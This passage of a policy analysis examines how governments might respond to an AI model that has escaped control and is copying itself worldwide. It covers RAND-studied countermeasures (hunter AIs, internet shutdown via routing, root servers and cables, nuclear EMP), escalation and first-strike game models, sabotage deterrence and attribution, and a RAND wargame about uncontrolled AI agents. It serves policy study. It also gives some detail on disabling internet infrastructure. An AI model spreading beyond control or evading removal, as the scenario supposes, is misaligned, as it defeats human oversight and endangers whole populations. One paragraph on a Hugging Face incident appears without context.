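All five rungs assume that A can find at least some of the copies or the buildings that house them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do about an AI that was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examined three of the measures that one country might conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. All three would intrude on other countries, but he focused mainly on whether they would work and discussed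 the danger of retaliation chiefly in connection with nuclear weapons.

The least destructive option is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. Digital vermin, as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A hunter/killer AI would try to find and delete the rogue AI. Either tool would need advanced hacking abilities to get into other people's machines and stay there. Vermeer thinks such tools may be more likely to work than the alternatives, but he calls them highly speculative. A tool constrained enough to stay under human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI. For B, this would be a more alarming version of the third rung, since A's government would have deliberately released a second program that spreads by itself. A built-in off switch might reassure B, but Vermeer notes that the rogue AI could discover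 and exploit it.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer examined three methods:

- **Routing.** Large networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest providers withdrew these announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Washington would have to control almost all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
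- **Names.** The domain name system turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes a shutdown more feasible, but stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly.
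- **Physical links.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. With more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, the rest would find other routes.

The escalation risk depends on the method of shutting down the internet. A government could switch off the root servers with the help of allies, although B would still suffer the disruption. Taking over foreign network providers would mean coercing or hacking them. Cutting cables or blowing up exchange points abroad would be sabotage at best. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI system, and governments would have to organize the cleanup and explain their actions to one another without the internet.

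The most extreme option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which the United States would create by detonating nuclear warheads in space. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and antennas, which can destroy connected electronics. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, it would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside about tenfold, and data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how well the attack would work without carrying it out.

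One explosion produces more than three-quarters of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering 10 percent of the Earth's 150 million square kilometers of land at that strength would also take about 150 detonations. The attacker would have to pause between them for the atmosphere to recover, and other nuclear powers would see the explosions and have time to respond before the series ended. Vermeer writes that the attack "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" unless governments had agreed on the plan and the attacker had credibly signaled its purpose. On the two-column ladder, it belongs above the fifth rung, as nuclear use.

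Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. He also thinks governments that had planned together would have better choices, because each could act within its own borders. In the running case, such planning could let B delete the copies on its own territory, so A might not need to use the third rung.

### Skipped rungs, different rankings and sideways moves

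States can skip rungs, as Johnson noted, so the first test is to look for jumps. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-enabled operations below the level of open conflict could turn a minor crisis directly into a major war. For every action by A, the analyst should ask how B would respond under the most alarming plausible interpretation. If A disconnects its own data centers at hour 48 without explanation, B might put its forces on alert even though A has done nothing outside its borders.

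The two sides may also rank the actions differently. To check, an analyst can have two teams order the same five actions separately, one as A and the other as B, and count how many of the ten possible pairs they put in opposite order. Suppose they differ on only one pair, with the A team ranking cutting links as worse than entering B's servers and the B team ranking it as milder. Even one such disagreement can matter, because this is the choice A is most likely to face, and A would enter the servers believing this was the milder course.

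The same *Preserving security* paper finds that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and that a state's reaction to an attack on its AI infrastructure will depend on how much its armed forces rely on that infrastructure. B's ranking could therefore change from one server to the next. The analyst can test for this by changing one fact at a time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses this method to decide which incidents deserve international attention, varying details of past incidents, such as the number of countries affected, to see when their classification would change. In the running case, the analyst could move a single copy from a university's server to a military one, or have A warn B an hour before entering, and then ask the B team to rank the actions again.

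Conflicts can also widen without becoming more intense. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, Morgan, Mueller and colleagues distinguish vertical escalation, a rise in intensity, from horizontal escalation, a spread to new places. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* traces horizontal escalation to strategists from the Reagan administration onward, who considered raising pressure in some regions while holding it steady in others. Later theorists applied the idea to separate policy areas, such as trade and climate.

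An escaped AI widens a crisis by itself whenever a copy reaches another country. If A deletes copies in State C, an ally of B, the action is no more extreme than it was in B, but it involves a third government. B could also respond to an intrusion by stopping exports that A's chip factories need. A single column cannot show these moves, so the analyst can add columns for other countries and for trade, and record what each side has done in each column.

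### Evidence on military retaliation for cyberattacks

Whether B would answer an intrusion with military force is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied for ordinary cyberattacks. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care about the means of an attack or only its effects. Their study, described in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018), used nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The versions varied the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout).

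Kreps and Schneider published their full study in 2019 and described the findings in Good Authority, a political science publication. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labor market and had each person read one of nine descriptions of an attack. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55 percent to a conventional attack and 62 percent to a nuclear one. This suggests that the means matter even when the death toll is the same, although support for airstrikes was substantial even after a cyberattack. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 120 read each description, and the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain.

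Other surveys also found some restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on a war game and a survey of 800 people, in which about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred escalatory offensive action. In an experiment by Leal and Musgrave (2023), Americans preferred to answer cyberattacks with cyberattacks but supported harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage rose. Leal and Musgrave, quoted in The World's *Ladder theory* (2022), write that there is "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack". If so, public opinion is unlikely to give analysts a clear threshold.

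The historical record is more reassuring than the surveys. Healey and Jervis (2020) found one main case of a state answering hackers with bombs, Israel's airstrike on a Hamas hacking unit, and Israel and Hamas were already fighting at the time. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), offered four reasons for this restraint:

- A victim may not have a suitable cyberweapon ready when it wants to retaliate.
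- The effects of such weapons are uncertain and often limited.
- Using one may sacrifice access that is valuable for spying.
- Cyberattacks seldom do enough harm to justify a military response.

In a later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, the same two researchers (both now named Lonergan) added that secrecy can give leaders time to calm down. They made an exception for threats to nuclear command systems, which could cause inadvertent escalation.

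Experts disagree about how far to trust this record. In the Atlantic Council paper *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer a way out of crises. A later Atlantic Council essay, *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, objected that two nuclear-armed peers had never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and found no research to justify confidence that such operations would be harmless. This objection seems right for the running case if A and B both have nuclear weapons, because most of the reassuring evidence comes from calmer times.

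### An intrusion that keeps growing

Some of the reasons for restraint would still apply to an escaped AI. B may have no cyberweapon ready to use against A, and it may not want to reveal its access to A's networks. But the harm could easily exceed that of past cyberattacks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have lacked strategic effects mainly because human experts are scarce, and that AI will ease this shortage. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain, because private companies would find copies of the AI in many countries, and some of those companies would publish what they knew.

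The surveys also asked about a single attack that had finished, while B's cabinet would face one that was still growing. People who opposed airstrikes after the first reports might support them after a week of failing hospitals. Leal and Musgrave's results suggest such a shift, since support for harsh retaliation rose with the damage.

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, borrow the concept of gain from control theory and define it as the ratio of a system's response to the stimulus. In an invented example with a gain of 0.8, each round of retaliation is 0.8 times as intense as the one before, so an initial shock of 1 falls to about 0.33 after five rounds. With a gain of 1.2, it grows to about 2.5. Healey and Singh judge that gain has been high within cyberspace, where attacks have become steadily more intense, but low between cyberspace and conventional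 war.

An AI that keeps spreading adds a new shock in every round. With a gain of 0.8 and a new shock of 1 each round, the intensity rises toward 5 instead of fading. If the shocks double each round, as the copies do, the intensity keeps rising for as long as the doubling continues, even though each government responds less forcefully than the last provocation warranted. Restraint between A and B would then slow the crisis, but ending it would require removing the copies.

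An analyst can reasonably assume that B is unlikely to respond to the first intrusions with military force. That assumption should weaken as people die, as the public learns what is happening, and above all if the AI reaches systems that control nuclear weapons. B could be more concerned about one copy in those systems than about the other 27 copies that exist at hour 48.

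## Testing whether either side gains by moving first

A government may use force to retaliate for an intrusion, but it may also strike because it expects its rival to strike, or because it fears what the rival will be able to do a year later. An analyst can test for the last two motives with a small game in which two states each choose between waiting and disabling the other's AI facilities.

### The two-state game

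Suppose that soon after hour 48 in the running case, A and B have each prepared a way to knock out the other's main AI data centers. B suspects that A's data centers are directing the intrusion. A suspects that B stole the model and will soon use it. Neither government knows what the other has decided. The payoffs in the table are invented and the same for both sides.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
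|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a side that waits | R = 0 | S = −10 |
| Payoff to a side that strikes | T = −2 | P = −6 |

A payoff of 0 means the crisis ends without lasting loss. A side that strikes a waiting rival loses 2, because it invites retaliation and gives up the rival's help in removing the escaped copies. If both strike, each loses 6. A side that waits while the other strikes does worst, since it takes the full damage and has less left to respond with.

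In this game, R is above T, so a government that knew its rival would wait would also wait. But P is above S, so a government that knew a strike was coming would strike too. Mutual waiting and mutual striking are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Let *p* be the probability, in one government's estimate, that the other will strike. Waiting then has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)R + *p*S, and striking has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)T + *p*P. Waiting is at least as good when

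(1 − *p*)(R − T) ≥ *p*(P − S).

R − T is what a side throws away by striking a rival that would have waited. P − S is what it saves by striking a rival that strikes as well. Solving for *p* gives the rule: wait if

*p* ≤ (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the invented payoffs, the limit is 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3. At that probability, both choices have an expected payoff of about −3.3. A government that puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent should wait, and one that puts it at 40 percent should strike, even though it thinks its rival will probably not attack.

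### What moves the limit

The limit changes as the crisis develops. If the AI spreads while both sides wait, R might fall to −1, which would lower the limit to 1/5. A government that put the chance of attack at one in four would have waited before the delay but would strike after it, even with no new evidence about its rival. If R fell to −2, the limit would be zero. If the two governments contained the AI together, R might rise to 2, because they would remove the copies faster and end the crisis with a working relationship. That would raise the limit to 1/2.

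Governments can also change the other payoffs. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into denial, punishment and positive inducements. Denial means hiding, hardening or duplicating facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, which Mueller thinks is hard to do credibly when an attack is limited or deniable. Inducements, such as technology-sharing agreements, make peace more attractive and so raise R, as joint containment does.

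| Change from the basic case (all invented) | R | T | P | S | Highest *p* at which a side should wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | −6 | −10 | 1/3 |
| Delay lets the AI spread | −1 | −2 | −6 | −10 | 1/5 |
| The two sides contain the AI together | 2 | −2 | −6 | −10 | 1/2 |
| Retaliation costs a lone attacker 2 more | 0 | −4 | −6 | −10 | 1/2 |
| Spare data centers reduce the harm to a side that waits | 0 | −2 | −6 | −7 | 2/3 |

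Protection raises the limit, as in the last row, only if it narrows the gap between P and S. If spare data centers reduced the damage by 3 whether or not their owner had also struck, P would be −3 and S would be −7, the gap would still be 4, and the limit would stay at 1/3. Protection helps most when it lets a government absorb a surprise attack and then choose its response without hurry.

Real governments will not share the same payoffs. Suppose A's limit is 1/3 but B's is 1/5, because the AI is doing more damage in B. Both governments know that either side might strike for reasons outside the calculation, such as a false alarm or an officer who exceeds his orders, and they put this basic danger at one in four. That is above B's limit, so B strikes on purpose. A can work this out, so it now expects a certain attack and strikes too. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* shows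 that both sides will strike if the basic danger exceeds the limit of the more frightened side.

None of these fractions is an estimate of anything real. But the limit depends only on the ratio of R − T to P − S, so multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding five to each, would leave it unchanged. The analyst can therefore ask officials which is the worse mistake, striking needlessly or waiting too long, and by roughly how much, without having to put a number on how bad a war would be. In the basic case, waiting too long is twice as bad. If officials couldn't say whether it was equally bad or four times as bad, the limit could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1/5, a range as wide as the one produced by delay and joint containment. An analyst should therefore trust the direction in which a measure moves the limit much more than the limit's exact position.

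### Preemptive and preventive motives

A government attacks preemptively when it believes a strike against it is imminent, and preventively when it fears a future loss of power or safety. In the game, preemptive motives depend on *p*, while preventive motives depend on R because they arise when a government expects peace to end badly.

Suppose B's officials examine the escaped copies and conclude that A's lead in AI will leave B at A's mercy within a year. For B, waiting is now worth −5 even if A never attacks, while striking a waiting A is still worth −2. B does better by striking, whatever the value of *p*. If A fears B in the same way, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's best choice is to strike, but when both strike, each gets −6, which is worse than the −5 each would get if both waited.

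The two motives need different remedies. A convincing assurance that no attack is coming lowers *p* and may stop a preemptive strike, but it won't stop a preventive one, because that attacker wasn't expecting an attack. To stop a preventive strike, A would have to convince B that it will not abuse its power later, or that a strike on its facilities would be futile or ruinous.

The most detailed study of the preventive motive is by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. They ask what would happen if states came to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) quotes their four main variables from the version that RAND published:

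- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well the available ways of attacking would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, is inevitable anyway

The first and last of these determine how bad peace looks, and so affect R. The other two determine T. A small shift in power would leave R close to zero. Even a large shift might not cause an attack if the potential attacker had no effective way to stop the shift or faced nuclear retaliation for trying.

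*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) argues that the danger of preventive attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. After analyzing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than an attack to prevent one. The abstract of the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings.

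A plausible explanation for that second finding is that the state with a monopoly on AGI would have better weapons and could attack with smaller losses, whereas the state without AGI, though it has more to fear, would be provoking a stronger enemy. In the running case, an analyst who looks only at B's fear of A could miss that A may fear B's engineers will copy the escaped model, and may be tempted to act before its lead disappears.

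Two historical cases give some support for taking the preventive motive seriously. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the cases also show that states can resist the temptation.

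*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons for doubt. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which makes bombing data centers extremely dangerous. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

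The incentive to move first depends heavily on beliefs that may be wrong. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. An attacker could never test a plan to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. If leaders accepted this, they would have much less reason to fear a rival's AI. Mueller replies in effect that stability depends on what leaders believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if no such strike is possible.

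The two sides may also hold different beliefs. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These doubts make a preventive attack less likely while they last, but they could change quickly, perhaps after the discovery of an escaped model that neither government can remove.

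### The case for deterrence by sabotage

In the two-state game, both sides already have something worth striking. MAIM, the regime of threatened sabotage, is meant to influence an earlier choice, whether to race for superintelligence at all. Its supporters disagree sharply with Burdette and Demelash about how likely preventive conflict is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high extreme of published views on this question, and Burdette and his coauthors at the low extreme.

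The argument for stability is that if a state rushes toward superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, since they fear both domination and a loss of control over the AI. They also have the means, because a leading AI project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and most companies protect their secrets poorly. A government that understands this should expect its rivals to sabotage an all-out bid for superintelligence, and so shouldn't begin one.

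Hendrycks and colleagues describe this situation as only potentially stable. To keep it stable, they want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, build data centers far from cities and allow some transparency about what the data centers are doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay answering their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare the policy to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. In the terms used here, both are preventive, because the target is not about to attack anyone.

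### What rivals can see

Sabotage can deter only the projects that rivals notice. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four difficulties in monitoring them. First, the easiest things to count, such as chips and data centers, may be poor measures of progress, which also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Second, progress may come in bursts that outpace intelligence agencies. Third, research is scattered across many laboratories. Fourth, monitoring requires spying, which is itself provocative because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it.

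Poor visibility leads to both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They sabotage a harmless project, and China retaliates. The opposite error is to miss a new model design that gives China superintelligence first. Because missing a breakthrough could be so damaging, Arnold expects governments to lean toward acting on weak evidence.

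Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause early or mistaken attacks but deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that the danger comes from the race itself, and that states would spy on one another's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them under any policy. They want governments to add formal verification, including AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

They are probably right about the source of the problem, but that doesn't show that MAIM reduces it. A false alarm does the most harm when a government has promised to act on alarms. Inspections would help, but they would also reveal where a project is vulnerable, so a state that expects sabotage has a reason to refuse them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to accept verification unless deterrence pushes them to. Arnold's objection implies that deterrence is unsafe until verification works. Any plan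 for MAIM has to work during the period when states have made the threats but can't yet verify much.

### Red lines and miscalculation

One objection in the best-known RAND critique of MAIM, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, is that nobody can say at what point a state should attack. Mazarr develops this idea in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so there may be no single threshold.

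Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which is an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do research on their own successors without people. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no country has tried to find out. Laws also constrain behavior despite using vague words such as "reasonable". But they concede that "AGI" is too vague to work as a red line.

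The comparison with a cyberattack on the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a blackout, but AI research could go from mostly to fully automated inside one company without any outward sign. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that transparency could support earlier red lines with wider margins.

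One argument for moving first is that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has gone too far when all other communication fails. This works only if the rival understands the signal. Covert sabotage is often even subtler than China's failed warnings in 1950, since the victim may mistake it for a technical fault.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's strongest charge is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near paranoia and a misreading could start a war. In Arnold's AI Frontiers essay, a state might reason that its rival will attack if it thinks the state is close to superintelligence, so the state must attack first. Schelling's model gives some reason to doubt such a spiral, because layers of suspicion added nothing to the danger when both players knew the basic odds, but Arnold argues that the two sides would not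 know them.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, escalation is unavoidable without cooperation between states, and MAIM turns an unplanned scramble to strike into a series of agreed steps. In the two-state game, however, a declared policy of sabotage may discourage a rival from racing, but it also raises the rival's estimate of *p*. If B's estimate rises from 20 percent to 40 percent after A announces such a policy, it passes the limit of 1/3 in the basic case, and B should strike first. To avoid this, each state would have to convince the other that it would attack only a project that crossed the red line, which is the part of the scheme that outsiders find hardest to observe.

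### Whether the threat would stop a determined state

A threat to destroy a project may not deter a state that would otherwise have to give the project up. Rehman and his coauthors point out that halting leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses the program either way. Schelling's formula quantifies this objection. A threat deters when the probability of sabotage is greater than 1/(1 + X), where X is the racing state's losses from sabotage beyond the project itself, divided by the value of a successful race. If X is 0, no probability is high enough to deter the state, and it may as well try. If X is 1, any probability above one-half deters it.

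Hendrycks and Khoja's reply amounts to a list of things that would make X larger. A racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, which would slow its research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would see that it was hostile and could consider harsher measures. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop the race, because tying the threat to the riskiest methods would push the racing state toward safer ones. This claim is more modest and easier to believe than the original promise that no power would dare to try.

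Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He argues that hitting hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland would take nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja instead stress how fragile AI projects are. Both positions can be partly right, because spoiling one training run is much easier than disabling a whole country's AI industry. MAIM is most credible against a single, concentrated project that a rival has already infiltrated, and least credible against a country with many capable laboratories, which is how Arnold describes the United States.

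### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would invest heavily in intelligence about the other's progress and in its own AI, so that neither feared falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience. Governments would hide, disperse and protect their AI facilities, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

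This strategy follows from Mazarr's belief that progress will be gradual and uneven. He expects a series of separate incidents to be a greater danger than a sudden grab for world power, and threats against a rival's data centers would not help with most of those incidents. The running case is one such incident. Mazarr admits that his conclusion could change if there is a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence, and that leaders who wrongly expect one might still act rashly.

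RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, described in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also relies on resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, so it neither tries to win the race nor restricts the pace of progress.

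Both proposals conflict with MAIM over whether states should protect their data centers. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated facilities, because an attack on them would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and would treat a state that hardened its project in defiance of warnings as openly hostile. The two-state game suggests that which side is right depends on why B would strike. If B fears an imminent attack, resilience lets it wait, as in the last row of the table of limits. But if it fears A's future power, seeing A bury its data centers may persuade it to strike before the work is finished. Protection is therefore safer when both governments build it early, before either believes that the other is close to a breakthrough.

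Promises of restraint have a different problem, because the state that makes one may later become strong enough to break it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty for breaking the promise may seem large today but trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and that the country's leaders may be replaced, or may change their minds once they are able to dominate. They conclude that fully reassuring adversaries would be very hard if those adversaries were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power.

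In practice adversaries are uncertain, and partial reassurance may be enough. A will dominate B only if AI can give a state decisive power, A is on course to get it, and A would use it against B. Suppose B gives each of these a 1/2 chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 1/8. If domination by A is worth −16 to B on the invented scale and waiting has no other downside, waiting is worth −2, the same as striking a waiting rival, and the limit is zero. Suppose A's promises and transparency then cut the last chance to 1/4. The overall chance falls to 1/16, waiting is worth −1, and the limit rises to 1/5. B still distrusts A a good deal but no longer has to attack at the first suspicion.

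### Shared risk and the incentive to cooperate

An AI that escapes control can hurt both states, and researchers have built several models to test whether this shared danger makes them cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. When Root adds growing risks of misuse, spread and loss of control, cooperation can become possible.

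A second RAND model shows the reason more clearly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts *c*.

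When the extra gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When *c* is larger, careful development by both becomes an equilibrium, but acceleration by both remains one too, however large *c* is. If one country is already accelerating, both incur *c* whatever the other does, so the other would only fall behind by holding back.

The waiting rule applies to this game too. If *g* is the extra gain and *c* is the shared cost, a country should develop carefully as long as the chance that its rival will accelerate is no more than 1 − *g*/*c*. As an invented example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 1/4, so that *g* is 2. A country should then tolerate up to a one-in-three chance that its rival will accelerate if the shared cost is 3, and up to three in four if it is 8. Greater shared danger makes cooperation easier to sustain under suspicion, though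 some trust is always needed.

If that trust is missing, fear of the shared cost won't stop the race. With *c* at 8, two accelerating countries each expect −2, but neither slows down because slowing down alone would bring −4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region" and finds that countries there race toward AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work in that model because they don't change the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also conclude that a shared view of the risk isn't enough unless each country can verify what the other is doing.

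The same structure appears in the running case once A and B start removing the copies. Each government can delete every copy it finds or secretly keep one to study. Keeping one gives a government an advantage over a rival that deletes them all, but it exposes both countries to a second escape. If officials think a second escape would do only slightly more harm than the advantage is worth, even a small suspicion of cheating will make them keep a copy. If they think it would be ruinous for both countries, they can cooperate despite serious doubts. Letting the other side's engineers watch the deletions would reduce those doubts.

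## Deciding when the cause is uncertain: attribution and misperception

A and B can work together to remove the escaped copies only if both believe that nobody sent them. For most of the first week in the running case, B cannot know this. Its government has to choose a response while its investigators are still working on attribution, which means finding out who or what caused an attack and whether anyone intended it.

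### Ownership, direction and intent

An AI incident raises three questions: whose system it is, whether anyone directed it, and whether anyone intended the harm. In an ordinary cyberattack, investigators who identify the attackers usually have a good idea of the other two answers, because people launched the attack for a reason. In the running case, the system belongs to a company in A, but nobody directed it or intended any harm. B will probably first learn who owns the system, and may assume that this answers the other two questions.

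*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for autonomous cyberweapons. It separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and stresses that proof of one is not proof of another. One example is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. In 2020, American prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, partly because the malware reused code from earlier Russian operations. But no public record shows who authorized the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. The paper considers weapons that a state has chosen to deploy. With an escaped model, the analyst also has to consider that nobody may have deployed it or commanded its deployment.

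A system's owner and the people directing it can also be in different countries. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) describes how a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, to spy on roughly thirty targets. A victim who had identified only the model would have looked for the culprit in the United States. Anthropic notes in its account of the campaign that agents can now make decisions with "only minimal, occasional human input", so even a directed attack may show few signs of human direction.

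Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but could not tell whose agents were responsible until July 20, when it and OpenAI compared their findings. OpenAI reports that, besides the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had records of the network name of an OpenAI server and of an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Outside investigators published their account of the agents' motives more than a month later, on August 26.

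In the running case, investigators establish the cause after a week, at hour 168. Judging by the July timeline, they could realistically trace the owner in that time but would probably need longer to prove that nobody gave the order.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Attribution was a central problem in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

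In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries have suffered similar attacks, and the US government does not know who is responsible. The players had to discuss likely culprits and recommend a response. In the second turn, a week later, officials have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown. The players then reconsidered their advice.

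The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

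They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while seeking its close help against a rogue AI. But they identified some steps worth taking whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Uncertainty did not always make the players cautious. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. They also wanted ways to deter other states, including China, from exploiting the crisis, but deterrent measures could easily undermine a request for Chinese help.

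The players asked for faster ways to find out who had made or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. They noted that most people with the necessary expertise work for private companies and that the government would have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information about the AI's behavior.

These results come from just 50 players across four sessions, and 33 of them were analysts from RAND or other research organizations. The last session was the only one made up entirely of current and former government officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. Its report is based on notes from the discussions, so it describes themes rather than counting how many players favored each response.

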